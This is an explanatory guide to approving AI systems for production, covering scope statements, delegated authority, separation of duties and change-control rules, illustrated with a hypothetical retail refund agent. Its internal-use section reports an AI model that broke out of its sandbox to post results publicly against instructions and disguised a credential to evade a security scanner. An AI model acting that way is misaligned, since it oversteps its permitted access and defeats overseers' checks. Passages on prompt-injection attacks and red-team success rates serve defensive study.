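# Approving AI systems for production: what approval means and who may give it

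## What it means to approve an AI system for production

Approving an AI system for production means permitting its use for real work and accepting the risk that remains. Organisations made this kind of decision about other software long before they made it about AI, calling it authorization, sign-off or go-live, among other names. The US government's version is unusually explicit. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* in December 2018. Under this framework, a senior official must decide whether the risk of running a system is acceptable, and a federal agency may not run the system until that official has authorized it. A shop or a hospital faces the same decision, even if it doesn't use these terms.

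Production is the use of a system for real work, with real users, data or effects, as opposed to testing. Rise8's *cATO Playbook*, a guide to delivering software inside the US government, treats software as in production where end users put it to its intended uses, whatever its label. So a pilot with 200 paying customers is production, and so is a developer's use of its own model inside the company. A silent trial, in which a system reads live customer conversations but its draft replies are never sent, is less obvious. It doesn't affect customers, but it handles their data, and that already needs someone's permission.

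Suppose a retailer wants to hand its customer service to an AI agent, meaning a language model that can take actions through software tools as well as write text. This refund agent would handle 50,000 conversations a day and could issue refunds of up to $200. No single refund would cost the retailer much, but if one conversation in a thousand ended in a mistaken refund at the limit, the retailer would lose $10,000 a day, or about $3.65 million a year. That figure leaves out customers who were wrongly denied a refund. Somebody has to decide whether to let the agent work with that refund limit and those risks.

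An approval is a decision, by someone entitled to make it, that permits a stated use of a stated system on stated conditions. The approver is the person or body that makes the decision, called the "authorizing official" in US agencies. In those agencies, the approver decides before operations begin and explicitly accepts the risk. Both features appear in CSF Tools' *CA-6*, a copy of the relevant entry in NIST's catalogue of controls, and both carry over well to private companies.

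### Findings and permissions

An assessment is a finding about how a system performs or whether it meets a criterion. Suppose testers run the refund agent on 2,000 past conversations and report that it handled 98.5% of them correctly. That finding can be wrong if the scoring was sloppy, and it may not hold at Christmas if the conversations then look nothing like the sample. An approval grants permission, so it isn't true or false. It can be unwise, and it can be void if the person who gave it had no power to do so. If an unauthorised deputy signs off a release, the approval is void even if the test results are perfect. The chief executive has the power to approve the release, but signing it off doesn't correct an error in the 98.5% figure.

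In its answers to common questions about the framework, NIST (2021) lets an authorizing official delegate nearly all of the work to a designated representative, but the representative cannot approve the package of evidence or accept the risk. An approval letter signed by the representative is therefore void, even if its format is correct.

People nonetheless treat several other things as approvals, most commonly a passed test. At 98.5%, the refund agent would mishandle 750 conversations a day. Whether the retailer can accept that depends on what those mistakes cost, who bears the cost and what human staff get wrong now, and the testers may not know any of this. A validation report, in which people who did not build the system examine it, may recommend release, but the recommendation is still advice to whoever decides.

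People can also mistake a certificate for permission to use a service, a subtler confusion that FedRAMP has documented at length. FedRAMP is the US programme that reviews and packages security information about cloud services so that agencies can use it in their own decisions. For years, a service that passed the review was called "FedRAMP authorized". In January, FedRAMP (2026) proposed new labels to separate its own designation from an agency's authorization to operate. It explained that cloud companies took the old label for government-wide permission, and that federal employees believed they could use any "authorized" service without their agency's oversight. It added that some agency security officials assumed FedRAMP or another agency was monitoring the service for them, and adopted it without reading the assessment materials.

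FedRAMP gives no counts and allows that such behaviour may be limited, so we can't tell from its account how often this happened, but it was enough to make the programme change its vocabulary. The new rules took effect on July 4, 2026, and FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* uses the term "certification" because far too many people had read "authorization" as a blanket acceptance of risk across the government. The certification levels could be misread in a similar way, and FedRAMP stressed in its January proposal that a level reflects the coverage and depth of the assessment materials, not how secure the service is. An agency that wants to use a certified service must still authorize it for its own use and, under FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), send in the letter. For the retailer, a security certificate from the company that supplies the model would be useful evidence, but it couldn't settle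 whether the retailer should let that model give away $200 at a time.

Deployment is the technical act of installing a version on live servers and sending traffic to it. Anyone with the right passwords can deploy the refund agent, including someone with no authority to approve it, and an approved version may sit unused for months. A system's presence in production is therefore poor evidence that anyone approved it.

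### The parts of a complete approval

NIST's framework requires the decision document to contain the decision, the terms and conditions, an end date or a review frequency, and any events that should trigger a review. The document can be only a few paragraphs long, as in *Authorization to Operate / Attestation of Security Assessment*, a template letter from the IRS, the US tax authority. In the letter, the official states that they have reviewed the results of an assessment, identified by its date, and finds the risk acceptable. The official then authorizes the application "in its existing environment" for three years, sets conditions for tracking the known weaknesses, and signs.

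A complete approval has seven parts, and for the refund agent they might look like this (the figures and job titles are invented):

| Part | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4 of the agent: the model, its instructions and its tools |
| Use | Conversations with retail customers about their own orders, up to 50,000 a day |
| Evidence | The test report on version 4, with its date and its list of known failures |
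| Conditions | A $200 limit on each refund; a halt to refunds once the day's total reaches $100,000; a person to handle every complaint about the agent |
| Duration | Six months, or until the model changes |
| Authority | The head of customer operations, under a written delegation from the chief executive |
| Residual risk | Mistaken refunds of up to $10,000 a day, which the approver accepts |

An approval needs to specify both the system and its use. If it doesn't specify the system, it covers only a name, and when the supplier replaces the model under that name, everyone still believes the agent has permission. An approval that doesn't specify the use lets the agent take on new tasks without further review. For example, someone could add a refund tool to an agent that the retailer approved for questions about deliveries, and nothing in the approval would forbid it.

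Evidence matters most after something has gone wrong, because if the approval doesn't identify the test report, no one can establish whether the approver knew about a failure and accepted it or never heard of it. Conditions require the system to stay within the setup that was tested. If the testers measured an agent with a $200 limit but the approval doesn't require that limit, an engineer can raise it to $2,000 without breaking any rule.

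An approval with no end or review date tends to stay in force until an incident draws attention to it. CMS, the agency that runs the US public health insurance programmes, usually authorizes a system for three years and requires a new authorization sooner if there is a major change. Three years would be a long approval for the refund agent, because its supplier may well replace the model several times in that period.

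The gaps described so far leave the extent of an approval open to dispute, but an approval from someone without the authority to give it permits nothing, however carefully the rest of the document is written.

The last part of approval is accepting risk, which is also the easiest part to skip. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all planned safeguards are in place. There is always some, and CMS gives the examples of a malicious insider and a new kind of cyberattack. Risk acceptance is the explicit decision to operate with that risk and take responsibility for it. Under NIST's framework, a weakness that the official accepts stays in the assessment reports, and the agency keeps watching for changes that would make it worse.

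Organisations can also accept risk without deciding to. FedRAMP used to require cloud companies to keep "plans of action and milestones", which listed known weaknesses and dates for repairing them. Its 2026 rules replace these plans with a list of "Accepted Weaknesses", on the grounds that companies mostly used the plans to accept weaknesses for long periods anyway. An organisation that keeps postponing a repair is accepting the risk without anyone having signed for it. This could easily happen with the refund agent, for instance if a ticket that reads "agent sometimes refunds twice, fix next quarter" stays open for a year.

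A retailer that borrowed the government's authorization letter would have to widen the risk statement to cover how the agent behaves. NIST's authorization covers security and privacy risk, including risk from suppliers, but much of what could go wrong with the refund agent falls outside both. The agent might misread the returns policy, or promise a replacement that the warehouse doesn't have, even if every security control worked. OMB, the White House budget office, directs federal agencies to adopt minimum risk management practices for AI that could have significant impacts on the public.

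### Responsible for the work, accountable for the decision

Approvals depend on the difference between "responsible" and "accountable", though people often use the words as synonyms. Someone responsible for a piece of work has to do it properly, while someone accountable for a decision has to answer for having made it, including for the consequences of other people's work that they chose to rely on.

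At CMS, many people have responsibilities in approving a system, but only the chief information officer can accept its risk. The system's owner assembles the evidence with a team. The package then passes through the developer, a cyber risk adviser, a security and privacy officer, the owner again, a privacy specialist, the agency's information security and privacy group, and the chief information security officer. It goes last to the chief information officer, whose signature makes the decision official and who can't delegate the acceptance of risk. Each reviewer may have caught something, but adding another would not change who accepts the risk.

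NIST also requires the system's owner and the authorizing official to be different people, to avoid a conflict of interest. The IRS letter has a signature line for each of them. The owner's signature is better read as a promise to follow the official's conditions than as joint approval, since NIST requires owners to acknowledge and follow those conditions. In the retailer's case, the engineer who ran the test is accountable if it was sloppy, and the head of customer operations is accountable for relying on it to let the agent spend the company's money.

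### "Approved" as a field in a model registry

Many companies keep their models in a model registry, a database that lists each version of a model along with its files and test results. Registries commonly have a field for approval. An entry in that field is not the approval itself, although it is easy to confuse the two.

In Amazon SageMaker, the machine-learning service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, the approval status of a registry entry can be Approved, Rejected or PendingManualApproval, according to AWS's technical reference *ModelPackage*. AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* explains that in projects built from Amazon's own templates, changing the status to Approved starts the automated pipeline that deploys the version. Changing it from Approved to Rejected also starts the pipeline, which then deploys the latest version that is still approved. So when the retailer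 rejects version 4 of its model, version 3 may go live because someone approved it a year ago, for a use that has since grown. Outside those templates, the effect depends on the setup. In the process that AWS's *Update deployment information (Studio)* describes, approval leads to deployment only if the customer has a rule that launches it.

The entry records the version number and the time of the last change. It also has optional fields for test metrics, a model card (a structured description of the model) and a description of the approval of up to 1,024 characters. Another field records who last modified the entry, and AWS's *DescribeModelPackage* lists this as an account identity and a user profile. These details identify a login but don't establish that the person had authority to approve anything, and the last person to edit the entry may not be the one who set the status. No field is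 reserved for the permitted use, the conditions, the expiry date, the source of the approver's authority or the risk that they accepted. A team could put all of these into the free-text and custom fields, but SageMaker doesn't require it.

AWS's documented workflow also does not separate the builder from the approver. A data scientist or an operations team evaluates the model, sets it to Approved if it meets their requirements, and then deploys it. This is a sensible way to manage versions, but if the same people built the model, they could not authorize it under NIST's rule.

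Some registries record more about what an approval covers. In C3 AI's *Approve Models in the Model Registry*, the approval entry has a field for scope, and users can attach files as supporting evidence. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Registry now supports defining machine learning model lifecycle stages* (2024) announced that customers can define stages such as development, testing and production and track an approval status for each. This separates approval for testing from approval for production, which helps if people check the stage as well as the status.

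None of this is a fault in SageMaker, whose documentation defines Approved only as approved for automated deployment. The retailer can safely use the field as a deployment switch if it keeps the signed approval elsewhere and puts the approval's reference number in the description. CMS has a similar arrangement, in which its tracking system shows each system's authorization status and a signature validates the decision.

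Approval is hard to identify when no person sets a version's status. AWS's documentation explains how to write code that sets the status from the result of a performance evaluation. Suppose the retailer's script marks any version that scores above 98% as Approved, and the pipeline deploys it overnight. The only decision anyone made was to set the release threshold at 98%. If the person who set it had the power to permit the release, and meant the threshold to permit it for this use and level of risk, that earlier decision is the approval, and the retailer ought to be able to produce a record of it. If an engineer picked 98% because it looked about right, nobody has approved the refund agent, even though it is spending money in production.

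## What an approval covers and when it stops applying

An approval covers what its scope statement describes: the version, configuration, use, users, limits and duration. The statement should be specific enough that an auditor who has never met the head of customer operations can compare the refund agent's approval with its live settings and tell whether the agent still has permission to run. "Version 4 of the agent" isn't specific enough unless the retailer has written down what version 4 consists of.

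### Writing a scope statement

The statement should give the identifier that software uses to request the model, because a brand name doesn't specify the version. For Claude Fable 5.1, from the AI company Anthropic, the identifier is claude-fable-5-1, according to the technology site tbreak. The statement should also include any settings that change how the model answers, such as whether it reasons at length before replying, and whether any other model may answer, because a supplier may pass certain requests to a different one.

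The system prompt is the set of standing instructions the model receives before a customer writes anything. Its wording affects the model's behaviour. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety instructions in the system prompt of the company's chat site improved its newest model's handling of harmful requests. A scope statement should therefore refer to a stored copy of the exact text, because a summary such as "tells the agent to be polite and follow the returns policy" would fit many prompts.

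The statement needs to list what each tool can do and which part of the system enforces its limits. A payment system can enforce a $200 refund limit by rejecting larger amounts, but an instruction in the prompt can't, because the model may fail to follow it. With only a limit on each refund, the agent could still pay out five times on one order, so the retailer also needs a limit per order.

Data sources matter for privacy and security. Attackers can hide instructions in anything an agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. Anthropic gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages. An attacker might hide instructions for the refund agent in a photo of a damaged parcel or in the notes field of an order. If an engineer later lets the agent read product reviews, strangers could also give it instructions through those reviews, which the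 testers never tried.

The statement should name each safeguard and require it to stay on. In Anthropic's browser tests, hidden instructions succeeded in 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 without added safeguards, and in none with the strongest set on. The second result is limited evidence of safety, because the testers had developed the attacks against an older model and did not adapt them to the new defences. Even so, an approval based on that result doesn't cover the same agent with those defences off.

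The approval statement should name the user groups and uses it covers, because test results may not carry over from one group or task to another. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains when federal departments must treat an altered system as new. Its examples include a change in the client population and the use of the system for a related service. US bank guidance also addresses models that a bank extends beyond their original use. Listing excluded uses also helps, at least those that someone is likely to propose within the year.

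The number of people affected by errors depends on volume as well as the error rate. If traffic doubled to 100,000 conversations a day, the agent's daily mistakes would rise from 750 to 1,500, which may be more than the complaints team can handle. The approval needs to state its start date, its end date and any event that would end it sooner.

For the refund agent, the whole statement might read as follows (the details are again invented):

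> 1. Model: the supplier's model dated August 3, 2026, with extended reasoning on. No reply from any other model may trigger a refund.
> 2. System prompt: only the text stored as prompt 4.2.
> 3. Tools: the agent may look up an order, check its delivery and issue a refund to the original payment method. It may not change an address, issue a voucher or alter an order.
> 4. Data: the customer's messages and photos, that customer's orders, and the returns policy of September 1, 2026. The agent may not read card numbers or product reviews.
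> 5. Safeguards: the payment system rejects any refund above $200 and any second refund on the same order, and it halts all refunds once the day's total reaches $100,000. The prompt-injection filter stays on. A person handles every complaint about the agent.
> 6. Users: retail customers in the United States who write in English through the website. This approval does not cover trade customers.
> 7. Uses: answering questions about the customer's own orders and refunding them. The agent may not handle injury claims or legal threats, or promise replacements.
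> 8. Volume: up to 50,000 conversations a day.
> 9. Duration: November 1, 2026 to April 30, 2027, or until the model changes, whichever comes first.

When an approval statement is precise, even trivial changes can require a new decision. Under clause 2, for example, the retailer can't correct a spelling mistake in the prompt without going back to the approver. Teams that find this intolerable tend to write vaguer statements, when they instead need a rule for which changes may go ahead without a new decision.

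### Why approving a model doesn't approve its products

Anthropic released one model under two names on September 1, 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is only for partners that Anthropic has vetted, in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. The two have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers, but different safeguards. Fable has extra filters that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, and Mythos relaxes some of those filters.

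Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code for weaknesses and suggest repairs for a person to review. Every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it, including those without direct access to Mythos. These access rules are consistent because a product that suggests repairs exposes much less of the model than direct access does. But someone who knows only that Anthropic has approved the 5.1 model can't tell who may use it, or for what.

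Test results for one configuration don't necessarily apply to the other either, and each section of the system card states which one Anthropic tested. Anthropic measured hacking ability on Mythos with its safeguards off. It reports no hacking scores for Fable, because Fable's filters caught the test tasks so consistently that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would have done nearly all of them.

This handover to an older model, which Anthropic calls a fallback, makes it harder to say what a customer has approved. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran its automated attacker against Fable 5.1 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Without the filters designed for prompt injection, 9.26% of the attempts succeeded. But Opus 4.8 served 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded against 9.77% of the requests that Opus answered and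 none of the 369 that Fable answered. In that setting, a customer who had approved "Fable 5.1 for coding" would have been running Opus 4.8 almost all the time.

Those scenarios contained attacks, so ordinary coding work would presumably trigger the fallback less often. On a different set of attacks, with a fallback rate of 23%, the older model was about as vulnerable as Fable, with success rates of 0.06% for fallback answers and 0.07% for Fable's own. A fallback can also make behaviour worse, even though it is a safety measure. Anthropic found that Fable with its fallbacks behaved slightly worse overall in its alignment tests than Mythos alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

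A retailer that builds its agent on Fable 5.1 therefore gets a model that Anthropic has decided to sell, along with Anthropic's test results, but Anthropic has not decided whether the agent may handle refunds. Anthropic's alignment tests focused on the model itself under various prompts rather than on apps, even Anthropic's own. Anthropic has not tested the model with prompt 4.2 and access to the retailer's payment system. The retailer has to test and approve that combination, just as a federal agency still has to authorize a cloud service that FedRAMP has certified.

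### When the supplier changes the model

Once the supplier replaces the model behind the identifier that the refund agent uses, the signed approval no longer describes the system in use, even if the prompt, tools and limits stay the same. A new model that handled 97% of conversations correctly instead of 98.5% would make twice as many mistakes. Even if the new model is better, the retailer has no evidence of that, because its test report covers the old one.

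NIST warns in its risk framework that changes made by outside providers can be difficult to detect. Professional testers at Gray Swan missed one when Anthropic made its latest models reason before answering by default. Gray Swan's software didn't explicitly set the thinking option in some runs, so thinking was on in runs labelled "without thinking", and the results appeared in earlier system cards under the wrong label. Gray Swan later found the error, and Anthropic published corrected figures.

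Turning thinking on or off can greatly change how often attacks succeed. In the corrected tests of Claude Opus 5 operating a computer screen without the extra filters, 0.18% of attack attempts succeeded with thinking on and 3.57% with it off. An approver who relied on a mislabelled result would have approved a configuration that nobody had tested, even though Anthropic had not secretly swapped the model.

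The retailer can protect itself by setting every option explicitly and asking for a dated version of the model if the supplier offers one. It can also write a notice period for model changes into the contract and log the model name returned with each answer. None of these would reveal a change that the supplier didn't announce or label, so the retailer should also measure the agent's work.

A small sample detects such a change slowly. If staff grade 200 random conversations a day, they should expect about three mistakes at the old error rate and six at the doubled rate, and six could easily be due to chance. Over a week they would grade 1,400 and should expect about 21 mistakes at the old rate and 42 at the doubled rate, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. By then the agent would have made more than 5,000 extra mistakes. A retailer that can't tolerate this needs a larger sample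 or a supplier that will promise not to change the model.

### Internal use

A company needs approval even to use its own model internally. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI had problems during limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model behaved in ways that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

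In one internal evaluation, staff gave the model a public benchmark about training a small language model in as few steps as possible and told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox was meant to block outside access, but the model spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then published the submission. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

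In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the computer that scored the submissions. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran. It wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Because each step could look acceptable by itself, OpenAI concluded that checking individual actions wasn't enough.

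OpenAI paused internal access. It built new evaluations from the failures and trained the model to keep track of instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows an entire session and can pause it. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

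This is OpenAI's own account, and it gives no incident rates. The replay was also an imperfect test, since the model may not repeat the same bad action on a second run. Still, the incidents are enough reason to require a separate approval for internal use. A company's own staff can give a model access to credentials, private code and computing clusters, which an outside customer usually can't. Internal use also affected people outside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already seen it and used its method.

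OpenAI may have found these problems only because it let people use the model, which is a good argument against requiring complete evidence before any approval. An approval can instead be narrow, covering for example 20 named researchers for two weeks, with a monitor running, no access to production credentials and a named person who can stop everything. Access to the model was already limited and monitored, and OpenAI says those limits let it find the problems and pause. A narrow approval would have added a named person who had accepted the risk of the trial. OpenAI doesn't say who authorised the first use, the pause or the return.

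The return required a separate decision because OpenAI had retrained the model and changed the safeguards around it. Any approval of the original system would not have covered the changed version.

### How approvals end

The simplest way to end an approval is to have it expire on a set date. The system then keeps running only if somebody renews the approval, rather than running until somebody stops it. Most of an expiry date's value comes from this change in default, and that value is lost if the retailer comes to depend on the agent. After six months, the retailer may have reassigned the people who used to answer 50,000 conversations a day, and the approver will then renew regardless of the evidence. Before signing, the approver should ask who would do the work the day after the approval ends.

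Review triggers are events that require the approver to review the system again before the approval's end date. They work best when they are based on numbers that someone already collects. For example, an automatic alarm can detect "mistaken refunds above $10,000 in a day", but people may disagree about whether there has been a "significant deterioration in quality". Each trigger should also come with a rule on whether the system keeps running during the review. Some software tools settle the similar question for code changes by cancelling a reviewer's approval as soon as the author makes further edits.

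Suspension stops the system temporarily, as when OpenAI paused access. Far more people should be able to suspend a system than to approve it. If the refund agent starts paying out on every complaint at 3 a.m., the night supervisor must be able to stop it without finding the head of customer operations. A needless halt angers some customers, but it doesn't commit the retailer to a risk that nobody has accepted. OpenAI's new monitor applies the same idea to single sessions. It can pause the model's work, and the user then decides whether the work should continue.

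Once an approval is withdrawn, the system can return only under a new one. In the US government, an authorizing official who finds that the risk is no longer acceptable can issue a denial of authorization to operate. If the retailer withdrew its approval, it would have to revoke the agent's access to the payment system, deal with half-finished refunds and make sure that no older version takes over, as can happen with SageMaker's automated pipelines. NIST's framework also has a procedure for retiring a system, in which the agency updates its inventory, notifies users and checks which other systems relied on the retired one. That check is easy to forget with an AI agent, because another team may have built something on top of it without telling anyone.

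### Three rules for change

Most changes to an AI system are too small to justify repeating the approval process, but a few are large enough that the old approval should no longer apply. The EU AI Act, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and NIST each provide a way to distinguish the two.

Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a change to a system already on the market or in service is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. A conformity assessment checks a high-risk system against those requirements, and Article 43(4) requires a new one after a substantial modification. Changes to systems that keep learning in use are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

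The refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, a category that includes hiring tools and medical devices, but the retailer could still use the rule. But whether a change "affects compliance" can be hard to judge without first testing the changed system. Canada's guide is easier to apply because it gives examples of what does and doesn't make an existing system count as new. Upgrading the system's analytical capabilities does, but security patches, routine maintenance, and retraining that leaves those capabilities much the same don't.

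The FDA, which regulates medical devices, can authorize a device and a bounded set of future changes to it at the same time, as the National Law Review explains. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lists three parts that the manufacturer should submit. The description of modifications lists the specific changes planned. The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change, including the scores that the changed device must reach. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. The FDA reissued the guidance under the same title in 2025 and kept these three parts.

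The permission holds only if the plan lists the change and the manufacturer follows the protocol. It does not cover a listed change that fails its test. If the manufacturer releases that change anyway, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order. The guidance is not binding, but the plans are based on a statute Congress passed in 2022. The manufacturer has to go back to the FDA to change the plan itself.

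Under NIST's ongoing authorization, the authorizing official repeatedly decides whether to accept the system's risk, instead of relying on an end date or a fixed list of changes. The agency must first have a process that keeps testing the system's controls and checks that the system stays within the terms of its approval. Staff report to the official at set intervals, after particular events, or both, and each report summarises at least what has changed in the plans and test results since the last one. A designated representative may help review the reports, but the official must decide whether the current risk is still acceptable, and can refuse to accept it each time.

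Ongoing authorization suits systems that change every week, provided that the official reads the reports. If nobody reads them, the approval becomes permanent in practice, even though monitoring continues.

The table applies each rule to three changes to the refund agent, treating the retailer as if the rule bound it.

| Change | EU: substantial modification | FDA: predetermined plan | NIST: ongoing authorization |
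|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompt | No new assessment if the agent still meets the requirements and serves the same purpose | Goes ahead if the plan lists this kind of edit and the agent passes the set tests | Goes ahead through normal change control; the next report covers it |
| New model version | New assessment if the first one didn't foresee it and it affects compliance | Goes ahead only if the plan specified this replacement and its tests | The official reviews the risk and continues or denies the authorization |
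| Refund limit of $1,000 | Unclear; depends on the purpose in the first assessment and the effect on compliance | Needs a new approval unless the plan listed it | Breaks a condition, so the official must decide before the change |

The FDA's method suits the reworded prompt best. The retailer could approve in advance any edits to the agent's tone or explanations, but not edits to the refund rules. The protocol might require staff to rerun the 2,000 test conversations and allow no more than 30 failures, which matches the original 98.5% pass rate. Clause 2 of the scope statement would then permit "prompt 4.2, or a later wording that has passed the protocol", and fixing the spelling mistake would no longer require a signature.

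But small edits can add up. If the retailer compared each prompt only with the one before it, ten edits that each lowered accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point would take it from 98.5% to 97.5%, and raise mistakes from 750 a day to 1,250. US law guards against a similar drift in medical devices. When a manufacturer justifies a new device by comparing it with an older one that has a change plan, it must use the older device as it was before any changes under the plan. The retailer should likewise compare each new prompt with the version the approver signed for.

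A new model version is harder to approve in advance. The FDA expects specific, planned modifications, which rules out approving whatever the supplier releases next. The retailer could perhaps list a named successor that it has already tried, with the same tests and a trial on a small share of conversations. Otherwise it knows too little about the replacement to accept its risks in advance. Under ongoing authorization, the official could decide quickly because the monitoring is already in place, but would still need test results for the new model. The refund agent's current approval is stricter than either method, because clause 9 ends it when the model changes.

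Raising the refund limit to $1,000 may take an engineer a minute, but it is the change that most clearly needs a new decision. At the rate of mistaken refunds assumed earlier, the daily loss would rise from $10,000 to $50,000, or about $18 million a year. That estimate may be too low, because a higher limit gives fraudsters more reason to attempt fraud, and the testers never saw how the agent handles a $1,000 claim.

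Under the EU's definition, the retailer could argue that the modification isn't substantial, because the agent's purpose is arguably still to give refunds and its accuracy may not have changed. The argument is weaker if the original assessment specified a $200 limit, or if the higher losses undermine the risk management that the Act requires. The retailer can't make that argument about its own approval, because clause 5 sets the $200 limit and the head of customer operations accepted losses of only up to $10,000 a day. Whether the same person may accept $50,000 depends on the chief executive's written delegation.

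## Who may approve, and where the authority comes from

An approval is valid only if an unbroken chain of authority supports it. For example, the head of customer operations can approve the refund agent because the chief executive granted that power in writing. The chief executive could grant it because the board of directors had delegated the running of the company, and the board gets its powers from company law and from the shareholders who elected it.

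In government, the authority to approve starts with legislation. An Australian law that lets a computer make official decisions must specify who may arrange for the computer's use, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), a guide for officials who commission new laws. That person will inevitably be senior, such as a minister or the chief executive of an agency. In the United States, a White House circular requires federal agencies to follow the risk framework that NIST wrote under a 2014 statute. The framework makes the agency's head, chief information officer and senior privacy official responsible for assigning people to the framework's roles and documenting who holds them.

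The chain of authority in a private business can be much shorter. Someone who owns and runs a shop alone can approve a chatbot for it without anyone delegating that authority to them, though the law still limits what the chatbot may do.

Seniority alone doesn't give someone the authority to approve an AI system. The retailer's chief technology officer may outrank the head of customer operations and know far more about language models, but can't approve the refund agent unless someone with the authority to permit it has delegated that authority to them.

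### How to test a claimed authority

The chief executive's delegation might read as follows (the terms are invented):

> From July 1, 2026, the head of customer operations may approve the production use of automated systems that serve retail customers. The expected cost of mistakes may not exceed $15,000 a day for any one system, or $40,000 a day for all of them together. The holder may not delegate this authority. It ends on June 30, 2027, or when the holder leaves the post, whichever comes first.

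Anyone checking the refund agent's approval should ask who gave the approver authority, which systems and what level of risk it covers, whether the approver may delegate it, and whether it is still in force.

An approver's authority depends on who granted it, because nobody can delegate more power than they have. If the board has reserved every decision about automated payments for itself, the chief executive cannot delegate those decisions, and any attempt to do so fails however clearly it is worded.

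It is usually easy to check which systems a delegation covers. This one covers the refund agent but not a tool that ranks job applicants, even if the tool is cheap and the head of customer operations wants it for the call centre.

With a $1,000 refund limit, the expected loss is $50,000 a day. This is above the $15,000 risk limit, so the head of customer operations can't approve the change and has to take it to the chief executive. The payment system halts refunds only when the day's total reaches $100,000, so on a very bad day mistaken refunds alone could come close to that amount. If the delegation covered "losses of up to $15,000" rather than expected losses, it would be unclear whether the refund agent was ever within it.

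The combined limit of $40,000 prevents a team from splitting a large risk into several small ones. Five agents that each lose $10,000 a day would each fall within the individual limit, but together they would lose $50,000 a day, as much as the change that the chief executive had to decide. NIST likewise has agencies consider the total risk from all their systems, including those that outside providers run. Money is only one measure of risk, so the delegation should also state whether the head of customer operations may accept a risk to customers' privacy.

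The holder can't pass on the power to approve, so a deputy can't sign while the holder is on holiday. The chief executive can avoid this by naming an alternate in the delegation. Otherwise, staff will either wait for the holder to return or borrow the holder's login, which would record an approval the holder never gave.

Delegations also lapse without anyone noticing, usually when people change jobs. Suppose the head of customer operations, who accepted the risk of the refund agent, leaves in February, but the approval runs to the end of April. The retailer should already have a written rule for this, such as giving the successor 30 days to review the evidence and either sign again or withdraw the approval.

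### Why the authorizing official can't hand over the decision

Under NIST's framework, only an organisation's authorizing official can accept a system's security and privacy risk. This official typically oversees the system's budget or is responsible for the work it supports, and must be senior enough to understand and accept the risk.

Tying approval authority to budgets and operations makes sense because someone who accepts a risk should also have the means to reduce it. The head of customer operations can pay for more staff to check refunds, or decide to do without the agent. A security specialist with no budget can only sign or object, and may be under heavy pressure to sign.

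The official can delegate the preparatory work to a designated representative, but not the decision, and remains accountable for making sure the representative does that work properly. If the official could delegate the decision too, the person accountable for a loss would not be the person who had weighed the risk. Busy officials would also tend to pass the decision down to the people closest to the project, who are often the keenest to release it.

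The rule can create a queue, especially at an agency like CMS, where one chief information officer signs for every production system. An organisation with hundreds of systems may need to appoint more approvers. NIST's requirement, as reproduced by CSF Tools, is to assign a senior official to each system, and it doesn't have to be the same official every time. Appointing a second official is different from letting the first pass on their authority, because the second receives authority from above and answers for their own decisions. The retailer's chief executive could likewise give the head of stores separate authority to approve systems used in shops.

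Federal authorizing officials must also be government employees. Contractors may test the system and write the reports, but accepting the risk is a government function, and a contractor's staff answer to the contractor. The rule doesn't bind private companies, but the same reasoning applies to them. The retailer shouldn't let the supplier's consultant approve the refund agent, even if the consultant knows the agent best, because the supplier earns money when the agent goes live and the retailer pays for the mistaken refunds.

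### Separation of duties

Separation of duties is the rule that whoever builds or owns a system does not also approve it. NIST applies it to system owners but otherwise lets one person fill several roles, as long as this creates no conflict of interest. An owner who has spent a year on a project has a deadline to meet and a reputation to protect. They may also believe in the system, which makes its flaws harder for them to notice.

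An approver who didn't build the system can still have a stake in it. NIST suggests that the program manager can serve as the system owner, and that the business owner, who needs the system for their work, can serve as the authorizing official. In the retailer's case, the head of customer operations didn't build the refund agent but might save millions in salaries by using it, which is also a conflict of interest. The framework seems to allow this because an approver with nothing to gain from a system would have little reason to accept any risk, and would probably refuse too often.

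Independent assessment makes up for part of this. The authorizing official must explicitly decide how independent the assessors need to be, within applicable laws and policies, so an official who wants a quick release could settle for friendly assessors. The retailer could prevent that by having the chief executive set a minimum level of independence, for example that nobody who reports to the head of customer operations may test the refund agent.

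Reporting lines can also undermine the separation between owner and approver, so an approver should never report to the owner of the system. If a junior manager in customer operations approved the agent and the head of that department owned it, two people would have signed, but the owner would decide the approver's pay.

Very small companies can't always separate the roles of builder and approver. A founder who builds an agent alone has nobody else to approve it. Paying an outsider to test the agent would help. The founder could also record that the same person built and approved it, so that a customer or investor can take this into account.

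### How Canada matches the approver to the impact

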